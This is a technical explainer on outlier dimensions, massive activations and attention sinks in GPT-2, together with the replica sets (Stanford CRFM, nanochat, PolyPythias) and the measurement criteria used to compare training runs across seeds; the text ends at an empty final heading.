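# Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks across GPT-2 training runs

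## What outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks are in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. GPT-2 represents each token as a list of numbers, and a few entries in that list have values far larger than the rest. The most extreme values occur at the very start of the text. Most of the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another, also goes there.

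These effects are called outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks. They also occur in models other than GPT-2. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has a handful of coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical one. They matter when comparing GPT-2 training runs because a few extreme values can determine how similar two models appear.

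### GPT-2 small and its residual stream

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI also released three larger models of the same design, with 24, 36 and 48 layers. For each token, GPT-2 small looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called the token embedding, and adds a second vector, called the position embedding, that depends only on the token's position in the input. GPT-2 learns a separate position embedding for each position during training, so the first position has its own vector, whichever token is there.

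The sum of the two embeddings is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector that each position carries through the model. Its 768 entries are its coordinates, numbered 0 to 767. Every layer contains two sublayers: attention, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately with the same weights everywhere. Each sublayer reads the stream and adds its output to it:

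h_new = h + F(h)

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a large number that an early layer writes into coordinate 447 stays there until a later layer adds a large number of the opposite sign.

Before a sublayer reads the stream, a step called LayerNorm rescales it:

LayerNorm(x)_i = g_i · (x_i − μ) / σ + b_i

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's 768 entries, and g and b are a learned gain and bias for each coordinate. The sublayer works on this rescaled copy, but the stream itself is not rescaled.

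Attention runs in 12 parallel heads per layer. Each head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers for every position: a query, a key and a value. The score from position i to position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √64. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik), with k running from the first position to i

The head's output at position i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sum stops at i because causal masking prevents a position from attending to later ones. The weights are all positive and add up to one, so a head must always attend to something.

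### Outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are unusually large at most token positions. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition for the last layer, as a dimension with extreme activations for the majority of inputs. Other authors call them outlier features, outlier channels or rogue dimensions.

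GPT-2 small's outlier dimensions are easy to see in an animation from Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), which shows the first 64 coordinates for 64 tokens as a text passes through the layers. One coordinate stays strongly positive and another strongly negative across many tokens and layers.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, put numbers on the effect. They ran English Wikipedia text through GPT-2 small in stretches of 128 tokens and drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. For each pair they computed the cosine similarity, a score of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The score is a sum over coordinates, to which coordinate i contributes

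u_i · v_i / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

so it is possible to see where the similarity comes from. In layer 11 the average similarity was 0.640, and three coordinates supplied 27.5%, 26.9% and 26.5% of it. With equal contributions, each coordinate would have supplied 0.13%.

The three coordinates must be large at ordinary positions too, because the first position alone cannot account for these shares. Only one token in 128 is at the first position, so fewer than 2% of random pairs include such a token. A single coordinate can contribute at most 1 to a pair's score, so these pairs could add less than 0.02 to the average through any one coordinate, while each of the three contributed about 0.17.

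### Massive activations

A massive activation is a single very large value at one coordinate and one position. The term comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which loosely requires a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. Its main example is LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. In one of the model's hidden states, at most four of roughly 40,000 values were massive. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. They all lay in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

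The values of massive activations hardly depend on what the text is about. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues then overwrote the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy evidently depends on these activations being present but hardly at all on their variation, which is why Sun and colleagues call them biases, in the sense of the constant b in y = Wx + b.

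GPT-2 is one of the models in which Sun and colleagues found massive activations only at the starting token. In GPT-2 small, the largest is in coordinate 447. In *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, Dial (2025) measured it at about 3,000 at the first position, with activations at later positions typically a hundred times smaller. Coordinates 138 and 378 also stand out. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) isolated the part of the first position's vector that comes from its position embedding, and found that all three coordinates in that part lie more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

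A value of this size changes what the next sublayer receives. Suppose that coordinate 447 holds 3,000 and the other 767 entries are close to zero. The standard deviation is then about 3,000/√768, or 108. After LayerNorm, and before the learned gain, the giant entry becomes roughly 28 and the other entries shrink about a hundredfold, so any information they carry about the first token is very small by comparison. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that, in layers 2 to 11, the raw vectors of tokens at the first position had a mean pairwise cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. This fits the description of massive activations as constants, although the overwriting experiments were on LLaMA2, not GPT-2.

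### Why the two are different, and why GPT-2 blurs the line

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are large at most tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single value at one coordinate and one token. Sun and colleagues checked whether the two occur in the same coordinates. They used a definition of outlier features from earlier work by Tim Dettmers and colleagues on compressing language models. Under that definition, a coordinate's magnitude must exceed 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than 25% of layers, in over 90 of 100 texts. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such coordinates and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of them had massive activations.

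A coordinate that is enormous at only one or two tokens of a long text does not pass the 6% test, and the massive coordinates in LLaMA2 were not large at other tokens. Researchers still use the terms loosely. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), for example, treats Dettmers's outlier features as the first observation of massive activations.

The separation is less clear in GPT-2. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, has outliers in the same coordinates at all positions, with the most extreme values at the first. They also trained a GPT-2 with about 130 million parameters. Its largest value, averaged over layers, was 7,018 at the first position and 1,015 elsewhere. The first value is about seven times the second, but both are far larger than normal.

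The evidence for GPT-2 small is more indirect. Dial noticed that the MLP weights that build up coordinate 447 at the first position also push it upwards at later positions, which is expected because every position passes through the same weights. Timkey and van Schijndel found three dominant coordinates, and there are also three massive ones, but this does not prove that they are the same. The three massive coordinates (138, 378 and 447) are probably not the full set of outliers, because the two outliers in Conjecture's animation are among the first 64 coordinates.

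A coordinate of GPT-2 may thus have a massive activation at the first position and be an outlier dimension everywhere else. The statement "coordinate 447 is an outlier" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the positions. An average over all positions mixes the two effects, and the mix depends on text length because the first position has more weight in a shorter text.

### Attention sinks

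An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention regardless of which token is there. Sinks appear in the attention weights a_ij, whereas outlier dimensions and massive activations appear in the residual stream.

Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the attention sink in GPT-2 small on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, school mathematics problems and computer code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56.3% of their attention on average, compared with about 3.4% if attention were spread evenly. The word in the first position hardly affected this share, which was 56.1% when they set the word's token embedding to zero and kept the position embedding. Kaul and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium, where the first position received 52% of all attention and was the most attended position for 76% of the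 head-token pairs they counted.

Some sources describe this as attention to the "BOS token", a dummy token that marks the beginning of a sequence. That name is misleading for GPT-2, which does not use such a token by default. Its sink is tied to the first position in the sequence, whichever token is there.

Attention sinks are usually explained by the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights for each token sum to one. Many heads are specialised and have no useful information to retrieve for most tokens, so the weight goes to a position where it is harmless. Kaul and colleagues point out that causal masking favours the first position, since it is the only one that every token can attend to. When they trained a GPT-2 in which the first ten tokens could all attend to one another, a sink still formed, but at the fifth token. In the released GPT-2 small, the mechanism that directs attention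 to the first position involves the large values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447.

Sinks and massive activations are closely linked in GPT-2. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 whose heads each had an extra learned key and value to absorb unwanted attention. Most of the attention went there, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss of predictive quality. A sink can also exist without massive activations. Dial trained a variant that replaces the first position's residual stream with a learned vector after every layer. The stream there stayed between −3 and 3, but the first position still received substantial attention. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier work and also concludes that the two occur together in models that, like GPT-2, normalise before each sublayer, but are not necessarily the same phenomenon. Anyone who studies a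 new training run therefore has to measure them separately.

### Seeds, replicas and the two questions

Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in a shuffled order. A random number generator produces the weights and the shuffle, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. A different seed gives different initial weights and often a different order of texts. A replica is a GPT-2 model trained from scratch with the same architecture as another but a different seed. The four models that OpenAI released are not replicas of one another, because they differ in size. Everything above about coordinates 138, 378 and 447 describes a single run.

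Nothing in the architecture distinguishes those coordinates from the others. Swapping coordinates 447 and 12 throughout the model, in the embeddings, every weight matrix and the LayerNorm gains and biases, leaves its predictions unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found outliers in their own 200-million-parameter model, although they argue that, in theory, individual coordinates should have no special significance. On that argument, a large feature should spread over all 768 coordinates, with roughly 1/√768 of its size, or 3.6%, in each, so a feature of size 3,000 would appear as values of about 108 throughout the vector.

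The first question in comparing GPT-2 runs is therefore what determines which coordinates the outliers appear in and how large they grow. The architecture, the data, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) and the seed could all matter, and location and size may have different causes. The architecture alone does not determine size, because the value of 3,000 fell to 1,000 when Dial continued training from the released weights.

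Outliers also affect comparisons between replicas. Take two vectors that each have one entry of 3,000 and 767 entries of size 1. If the large entries share a coordinate, the cosine similarity is above 0.999, even when all the remaining entries have opposite signs. If the large entries are in different coordinates, it is below 0.001, even when every entry agrees in sign. The cosine similarity between two such runs would therefore depend almost entirely on whether their outliers share a coordinate. The same vectors are also inputs to probes, which are small classifiers that test what information a model's activations hold, and to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. The effect of a misplaced outlier on these tools is harder to predict from a formula.

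## Which GPT-2 replicas exist and what differs between them

Answering both questions requires several GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seed. OpenAI released one model of each size, so the replicas come from other groups. A set of ten models from 2021 matches the original design most closely. Newer sets have more seeds or compare optimisers, but they also change the architecture.

### The Stanford models

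In 2021 Stanford CRFM, the Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University, released five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 Medium models, which have 355 million parameters each. The project was called Mistral and has no connection with the French company Mistral AI. All ten models trained for 400,000 steps, or weight updates, on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and never released. The code repository, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral*, lists a name and a seed for each model:

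| Seed | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Alias | Arwen |
| 49 | Battlestar | Beren |
| 81 | Caprica | Celebrimbor |
| 343 | Darkmatter | Durin |
| 777 | Expanse | Eowyn |

A Small and a Medium model with the same seed do not correspond to each other, because their weight matrices have different shapes and the same random numbers end up in different places.

Each run has about 600 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) counts 609 per run. There is one every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 2,000, every 100 up to step 20,000 and every 1,000 after that. Forty-eight come from before step 2,000, enough to show roughly when a coordinate starts to outgrow the rest. Of the eleven model families the study compared, only the Stanford models and the Pythia family had public intermediate checkpoints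 that worked with TransformerLens, a widely used library for inspecting activations.

The whole set takes up 22 terabytes, but each checkpoint can be downloaded separately. Each one is a branch of its model's Hugging Face repository, and Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* shows how to fetch it. The file list of Stanford CRFM's *alias-gpt2-small-x21* shows that the final weights of Alias are 16-bit numbers. Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic is still safer when measuring extreme activations, because standard 16-bit floating-point numbers only go up to 65,504.

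### How their attention differs from OpenAI's

Stanford CRFM ran into that limit during training because it used mixed precision, which saves time and memory by doing much of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers. Some runs crashed, and the logs showed attention scores growing until they overflowed. The overflow happened at different points in different runs and was worse in larger models. Training in full 32-bit precision worked, but changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the settings of the Adam optimiser did not help.

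The team found two remedies in other groups' code and adopted both. One is to calculate the attention scores in 32-bit numbers. The other is to divide them by the layer's number, so that the score from position i to position j becomes

s_ij = q_i · k_j / (√64 · ℓ), with ℓ = 1 for the first layer and 12 for the last

OpenAI's model has no ℓ in this formula. Stanford CRFM's *Differences between Mistral and Hugging Face* describes the division as protection against overflow, but dividing also changes the model's output for a given set of weights. The 32-bit calculation affects only rounding.

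The division affects how large the differences between dot products must be to produce an attention sink. Suppose a token can attend to 30 positions, and all but the first have the same score. For the first position to receive 56% of the attention, its score must exceed the others by ln(29 × 0.56/0.44), or about 3.6. In every layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, that requires a difference of about 29 between the dot products. In the last layer of a Stanford model, it requires about 346. Larger query and key weights can make up for this, but the weights start small, and weight decay pulls them towards zero. A Stanford model may therefore develop weaker sinks in its later layers, or develop equally strong sinks in a somewhat different way. The first layer is unaffected, since ℓ is 1 there.

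It is also easy to load the models without the division. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx` turns on the division and `reorder_and_upcast_attn` turns on the 32-bit calculation. Both are on in the configuration file that Stanford CRFM published for Celebrimbor, but the library's *GPT-2* documentation lists them as off by default and describes the defaults as similar to OpenAI's model.

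Until early 2026, however, the library ignored the division without warning when it ran attention through either of two fast routines, SDPA and FlashAttention. Hugging Face's code change *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention* corrected the error. In a version without the fix, the scores in the last layer are 12 times too large for a small Stanford model and 24 times too large for a Medium one. The softmax then concentrates attention too sharply, which changes every later activation. Requesting the library's plain "eager" routine avoids the problem. A simple test for the error is to run the same text through the eager routine and a fast one and check that the losses agree. Older measurements of the Stanford models may contain the error, so they are worth checking in the same way.

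### The warning about structural flaws

The two remedies stopped the crashes, but Stanford CRFM warned that many of the runs might have "structural flaws", because the loss scale was noticeably lower in some runs than in others.

Mixed-precision training uses a loss scale because small gradients would round to zero in 16-bit numbers. The software multiplies the loss by this large factor before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by it. If a gradient overflows, the software skips that update and lowers the factor. A persistently low loss scale therefore suggests that gradients kept overflowing at higher values. The team did not know whether other groups' models had the same problem, or what it would mean for people using them.

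The warning does not name the affected runs, but the team published its training dashboards, including those of failed runs, so the loss scales can be compared. If one of the five small models has much larger outliers than the other four, the dashboards are the first place to check, because that run may be damaged rather than an example of normal variation between seeds. Low loss scales and large activations need not occur together, though, since the loss scale responds to gradients.

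The seed does not fully determine the result of even an undamaged run. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated training runs of several models, including GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium, with the same data, settings and nominal seed. The loss still changed by up to 0.0029, probably because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. This difference is small, but the loss does not measure whether the outliers stayed in the same coordinates. Without repeat runs of the same seed, researchers cannot tell how much of the difference between two seeds is due to the seed.

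### Why OpenAI's model is not a sixth replica

It is tempting to treat OpenAI's GPT-2 small as one more member of the Stanford set. The two designs have the same number of layers, heads and coordinates, the same vocabulary and the same kind of learned position embeddings. The same text therefore produces the same tokens at the same positions, and vectors of the same length. But going from OpenAI's model to Alias changes at least four things:

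- the training text, from WebText to OpenWebText
- the attention formula, through the division by layer number
- the training procedure, including its length, numerical precision and optimiser settings
- the seed

The third item is the hardest to determine because OpenAI published few details of its training. Stanford CRFM's documentation page *Training* shows the log of a GPT-2 small demonstration run, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, a weight decay of 0.1 and 512 texts per step. That run used a different dataset, so its settings are only a guide to those of the released models. The file `training_args.bin` in the Alias repository is a better source.

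If coordinate 447, where OpenAI's model has its largest massive activation, turns out to be ordinary in Alias, any of the four changes could be responsible. An effect that appears in both models would be more informative, because it persists despite all four changes. Comparing Stanford models of the same size is the right way to measure the influence of the seed itself. Five models give ten pairs, although the pairs are not independent. Each run has a single seed, so the initial weights and data order presumably change together between runs.

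*gpt2 124m fineweb mojo* is a GPT-2 small that an independent developer trained from scratch in 2026 on about 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. It uses GPT-2's architecture without modification, so comparing it with the Stanford models can show whether an effect missing from them returns when attention has its original form. There is only one run, so it can't be used to measure variation between seeds.

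### Newer sets with altered architectures

The largest recent set has 24 models based on nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training small language models. The page *Scaling Ladder*, by jkminder, describes three sizes with eight seeds each. The smallest has 12 layers and 768 coordinates, like GPT-2 small. Models of the same size differ only in the seed, which sets both the initial weights and the data order.

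The resemblance to GPT-2 mostly ends with those dimensions. Several of the changes affect exactly the parts of the model that matter for outliers and sinks:

| Part | GPT-2 small | Nanochat ladder, smallest size |
|---|---|---|
| Position information | Learned vector added to the residual stream | Rotation of queries and keys |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm with learned gain and bias | RMSNorm, with no mean subtraction and no learned parameters |
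| Attention | 12 heads, each reaching back to the first position | 6 heads, with short windows in most layers |
| Queries and keys | Used as computed | Normalised before the dot product |
| Residual stream | Each sublayer adds its output | Also rescaled at each layer, with the input embedding added again |

Unlike GPT-2 small, the nanochat models have no position embedding to set the first position apart, and in layers with a short attention window, tokens beyond the window cannot attend to the first position. Their training data also contains a marker at the start of a text, so a sink could form on that token. A missing or different sink in these models would therefore not be evidence about the seed's effect in GPT-2.

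The ladder's main run keeps a constant learning rate. For each of 20 marks in training, a side branch leaves the main run before the mark, and its learning rate falls until it reaches the mark. At the smallest size, this takes 750 million tokens. The finished models at successive marks are therefore ends of separate branches, not stages of one run. The main run's checkpoints from just before each branch are better for following a coordinate through training. For seed 1 of the smallest size, the first two are from steps 500 and 3,000, so the early growth of outliers is much easier to see in the Stanford set.

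The *GPT-2 Checkpoint Archive* contains runs with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each weight matrix's update about equally strong in all directions. Each optimiser has runs with three seeds (42, 43 and 44), with snapshots every 1,000 steps up to 10,000. The main runs use rotary positions, as nanochat does. The archive also includes final checkpoints of models with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, and of models with fixed sine-wave position vectors.

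The models trained with the two optimisers share the rotary design, so a difference between them could reveal an effect of the optimiser if the other settings match. The archive's description doesn't give the model size or the training data, so anyone making this comparison has to establish them first. The archive is also incomplete, as one of the extra runs, which used Muon in 32-bit precision with seed 43, survives only from step 7,000 onwards. The runs last 10,000 steps, compared with 400,000 for Stanford's, so an outlier that looks small may still have been growing.

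Dial's retraining runs serve a narrower purpose, as do the models that researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, trained to study the stability of attention heads.

### PolyPythias

The best-documented set of seeds is outside the GPT-2 family, in Pythia, a group of models that the research organisation EleutherAI built for studying training. *Pythia* (2023) included only one run of each model, because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million, and pointed to the Stanford models as a set with several seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. Each run has 143,000 steps and 154 checkpoints. Pythia models use rotary positions and run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so their results may not apply to GPT-2.

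Runs of a given size mostly reached similar accuracy, but different seeds agreed only moderately in their answers to multiple-choice questions, with a score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The timing of learning was more consistent across seeds. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), attention heads that attend to the previous token began to develop around step 1,000 in every seed of the 14-million-parameter model.

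The loss of two runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, jumped during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their weight statistics had begun to diverge from those of the other runs long before their accuracy suffered. Van der Wal and colleagues call these runs "outlier seeds". The term is unrelated to outlier dimensions, which healthy runs also have. Measurements would be needed to tell whether the outlier dimensions in these two runs are unusual.

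The two-standard-deviation rule would not work on the Stanford models because there are only five of them, and no value in a group of five can be more than two standard deviations from the group's average. Finding a damaged run requires checking its loss scale or training curve.

In the 50 main runs, the seed changes both the initial weights and the data, including how documents are joined into training texts. The texts themselves therefore differ between seeds, not just their order. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection page also lists six models with 160 million parameters that change only one of the two. Three keep the original run's initial weights and change the data order, and three keep the data order and change the initial weights. If the outliers stay in place when only the data order changes but move when only the initial weights change, the initial weights determine their location,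 at least in Pythia. None of the GPT-2 sets allows such a direct test.

| Runs | What varies | What the comparison can test |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford CRFM, 5 small and 5 Medium | Seed, within each size | Whether GPT-2 runs share outlier coordinates and sizes, and when outliers appear |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small and a Stanford small model | Seed, data, attention formula and training procedure | Whether an effect survives all of these changes, but not which one removes it |
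| OpenAI's GPT-2 small and *gpt2 124m fineweb mojo* | Seed, data and training procedure | Whether an effect recurs with the original attention formula |
| Nanochat ladder, 3 sizes with 8 seeds each | Seed, within each size | How much outliers vary between seeds in a newer design |
| *GPT-2 Checkpoint Archive*, main runs | Optimiser (Adam or Muon) and 3 seeds | Whether the optimiser affects outliers in a rotary model, if other settings match |
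| PolyPythias, 5 sizes with 10 seeds each | Seed, within each size | How much outliers vary across ten runs, and whether runs with loss spikes differ |
| PolyPythias 160M, 3 data-order runs and the original | Data order only | Whether data order moves or resizes outliers |
| PolyPythias 160M, 3 initial-weight runs and the original | Initial weights only | Whether initial weights move or resize outliers |

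## Measuring the extreme values in a single run

Comparing two replicas requires measuring both with the same procedure. Published figures for GPT-2 come from different texts, layers and thresholds, so they are rarely a suitable baseline for a new run. It is safer to measure every model, including OpenAI's, with the same procedure.

### Recording the residual stream

The procedure has four steps:

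1. Fix the prompts. Every replica gets the same texts, cut to the same number of tokens.
2. Record the residual stream after every layer. In GPT-2 small this gives 13 vectors per position: the sum of the embeddings and the stream after each of the 12 layers.
3. Put the vectors from the first position in one group and those from all other positions in another.
4. For each layer, group and coordinate, compute the maximum absolute value, the mean absolute value and the standard deviation.

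Ran-Milo and colleagues cut their texts to equal length so that datasets with longer texts would not count for more. Equal lengths also make padding tokens unnecessary. The datasets should also have the same number of texts, because adding tokens can raise a maximum but never lower it.

For coordinate i in a group of N vectors, the three statistics are

M_i = max |x_i|

A_i = (1/N) Σ |x_i|

D_i = √( (1/N) Σ (x_i − m_i)² ), where m_i is the ordinary mean of x_i

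D_i describes one coordinate across many tokens, unlike the σ in LayerNorm, which describes one token across 768 coordinates.

The three statistics are most useful together. A coordinate with a large maximum but a small mean absolute value is large at only a few tokens. If the mean absolute value is large and the standard deviation is small, the coordinate has almost the same value every time, as with the massive activations that Sun and colleagues measured in LLaMA2. The sign of m_i is also worth keeping, since most outliers are either always positive or always negative.

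### Thresholds for single coordinates

The best-known threshold comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022), which counts a feature as an outlier if its magnitude reaches 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of positions. Dettmers and colleagues chose 6 because compressing a model to 8-bit numbers stopped harming its predictions once all features of that size kept their 16-bit precision. They chose the two percentages so that their smallest model would have a single outlier.

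OpenAI's GPT-2 small has one such coordinate, with a median value of −7. It only just qualifies, because it appears in 25% of layers and at 6% of positions. A replica with slightly smaller values would have no outliers, so finding one outlier in one run and none in another is weak evidence that the runs differ.

A median of −7 is much smaller in magnitude than a massive activation of 3,000 because *LLM.int8()* examines the inputs to the attention projections and to the first MLP matrix, most of which come after a LayerNorm. Values in the raw residual stream exceed a threshold of 6 much more easily. Elhage and colleagues applied that threshold to the residual stream of their own model, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded it at least once in 131,072 tokens.

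The threshold can also be too high. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) reports no outlier dimensions under Dettmers's definition in any of its 6-billion-parameter variants. Lowering the threshold to 4.2, the value at which a 410-million-parameter model had exactly one outlier dimension, still left most variants with none. The paper's rule of counting a coordinate only if it stood out in all 20 samples of text is worth copying.

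Sun and colleagues define a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and around 1,000 times the median. This criterion works best when there is a wide gap between the largest values and the rest. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-13B, the second-largest value is 781 and the third is 51, so the exact threshold hardly matters. In GPT-2, however, the ordinary entries grow from layer to layer. A constant spike of 3,000 meets the criterion while the median is below 3, but fails it in later layers as the median rises. Recording the largest values alongside the median avoids this problem.

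*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a threshold of 1,000 times the mean absolute value, with the mean taken over a whole hidden state containing many tokens. No value could pass this threshold if the mean were taken over a single vector of 768 entries, because the largest absolute value can be at most 768 times the mean.

Their rule for attention has a similar limit. It counts a token as a sink only if the total attention the token receives exceeds 1,000 times the average, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) presents it as a practical criterion. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so the average total is one, and no token in a text of T tokens can receive more than T. The rule therefore cannot detect a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Even at GPT-2's maximum of 1,024 tokens, the first position would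 need almost 98% of all attention to count as a sink.

Ran-Milo and colleagues selected coordinates 138, 378 and 447 because their absolute values exceeded the vector's mean absolute value by at least three standard deviations. This threshold adapts to the scale of the vector, but it can select ordinary values and miss real outliers. In a vector of 768 Gaussian numbers, which has no real outliers, about seven entries pass by chance. A very large spike can hide smaller outliers by inflating the standard deviation. If one entry is 3,000, another is 300 and the rest are around 1, the threshold is about 330 and the rule misses the 300. Removing the selected coordinates and applying the rule again would reveal it.

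Neither weakness affects the three coordinates, which are all more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In a 768-entry vector, the squared distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations, add up to 768. Three entries beyond 15 contribute at least 675 of that, or 88% of the vector's variance.

Macocco and colleagues designed their criterion to find outlier dimensions in the last layer. They rank the absolute values of all dimensions over 50,000 texts and call a dimension an outlier if its median absolute value is in the top 1%. An outlier must therefore be in the top 1% for at least half of the texts, so at most 2% of dimensions can qualify, which is 15 in GPT-2 small. They measure only at the end of each 100-word context, so the criterion misses a spike that occurs only at the first position. In the models they studied, which did not include GPT-2, most of the last-layer outliers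 were not outliers in earlier layers, so a list from the last layer does not show which dimensions are outliers in the middle of the network.

### Kurtosis

Kurtosis describes the whole vector with one number and needs no threshold. For a vector with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = [ (1/768) Σ (x_i − μ)⁴ ] / [ (1/768) Σ (x_i − μ)² ]²

A Gaussian vector has a kurtosis of about 3, and a much higher value reveals that the model favours particular coordinates.

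Suppose that one entry is s and the other 767 are zero. The mean is close to zero, so the average fourth power is about s⁴/768 and the average square is about s²/768. The kurtosis is then

(s⁴/768) / (s²/768)² = 768

or 766 with the small mean included. The size s cancels out. It matters only when the other entries are not zero, as in this example, where they are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1:

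| Size of the spike | Approximate kurtosis |
|---|---|
| No spike | 3 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 30 | 225 |
| 100 | 660 |
| 1,000 | 765 |
| 3,000 | 766 |

Kurtosis therefore cannot distinguish a replica with a spike of 1,000 from one with a spike of 3,000. It does depend on the number of spikes, and falls to about 255 when there are three of equal size. Because a lower kurtosis can mean more outliers rather than weaker ones, any table of results should also report the maximum.

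Kaul and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with about 130 million parameters. Its kurtosis, averaged over layers, was 515 at the first position and 142 elsewhere. Both values are far above 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, which is further evidence that GPT-2's outliers are not confined to the first position.

The upper limit rises with the width of the vector, from 766 in GPT-2 Small (768 entries) to 1,022 in GPT-2 Medium (1,024 entries). Kaul and colleagues' other measure, the square of the largest entry divided by the sum of all squares, is easier to interpret when comparing model sizes. It is close to 1 at any width when a single entry dominates, and between 0.01 and 0.02 for a Gaussian vector of 768 entries.

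Elhage and colleagues compute the kurtosis of each token's vector and then average over tokens. Pooling the values of a 40-token text first would let a single spike raise the kurtosis to about 30,000. SciPy's kurtosis function subtracts 3 by default, so a Gaussian vector comes out at 0 instead of 3.

The criteria respond differently to the two kinds of outlier in GPT-2 small:

| Criterion | Spike at the first position only | Coordinate large at most positions |
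|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of 6 (Dettmers) | Missed in texts of 17 tokens or more | Found, if it is still large after LayerNorm |
| Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median (Sun and colleagues) | Found, until the median grows too large | Usually missed |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | Found in the first position's vector | Found, unless a larger spike hides it |
| Median in the top 1% (Macocco and colleagues) | Missed | Found |
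| Kurtosis | Raised at the first position, without identifying the coordinate | Raised at most positions, without identifying the coordinate |

Measuring a new run requires at least one criterion for each kind of extreme value. Applying the three-standard-deviation rule to the first position's average vector and the top-1% rule to the remaining positions would cover both kinds.

### A score for the attention sink

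The sink score is the mean attention that tokens in the second half of a text give to the first position. For one head and a text of T tokens, with T even,

S = (2/T) Σ a_i1, with i running from T/2 + 1 to T

Averaging S over texts, heads and layers gives one number for the model. Ran-Milo and colleagues averaged over layers 4 to 11 of 12, because sinks are weaker in the first three layers and the last layer.

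Including early tokens would inflate the score and make a model with no sink seem to have a weak one, because early tokens have few positions to attend to. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second only to itself and the first. If every token in a 40-token text spread its attention evenly, the first position would receive an average of 10.7% of each token's attention over the whole text, but only 3.4% over the second half.

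Another measure includes the early tokens. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) average each head's attention to the first position over all tokens, count the head as a sink head if the average exceeds 0.3, and report the percentage of sink heads. This percentage tends to fall as texts get longer, so they fix the length at 64 tokens. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) also uses the 0.3 threshold, adapted to a family of models without standard attention.

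On this measure GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's four GPT-2 models, scored 77.0% on natural text, 70.3% on random tokens and 62.3% on a single repeated token. LLaMA and Mistral models scored zero on the repeated token. The choice of prompts therefore matters less for GPT-2 than for those models, but it still has a noticeable effect.

The percentage of sink heads can change sharply while the mean sink score barely changes. For example, if every head's attention to the first position fell from 0.31 to 0.29, the percentage would drop from 100 to 0. Another common statistic is how often the first position receives the most attention. In one of Kaul and colleagues' retrained models, it did so for 53% of head-token pairs, although it received only 46% of all attention. Saving S for every head makes it possible to see whether a difference between two replicas comes from a few heads or all of them.

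### Why two measurements of the same model disagree

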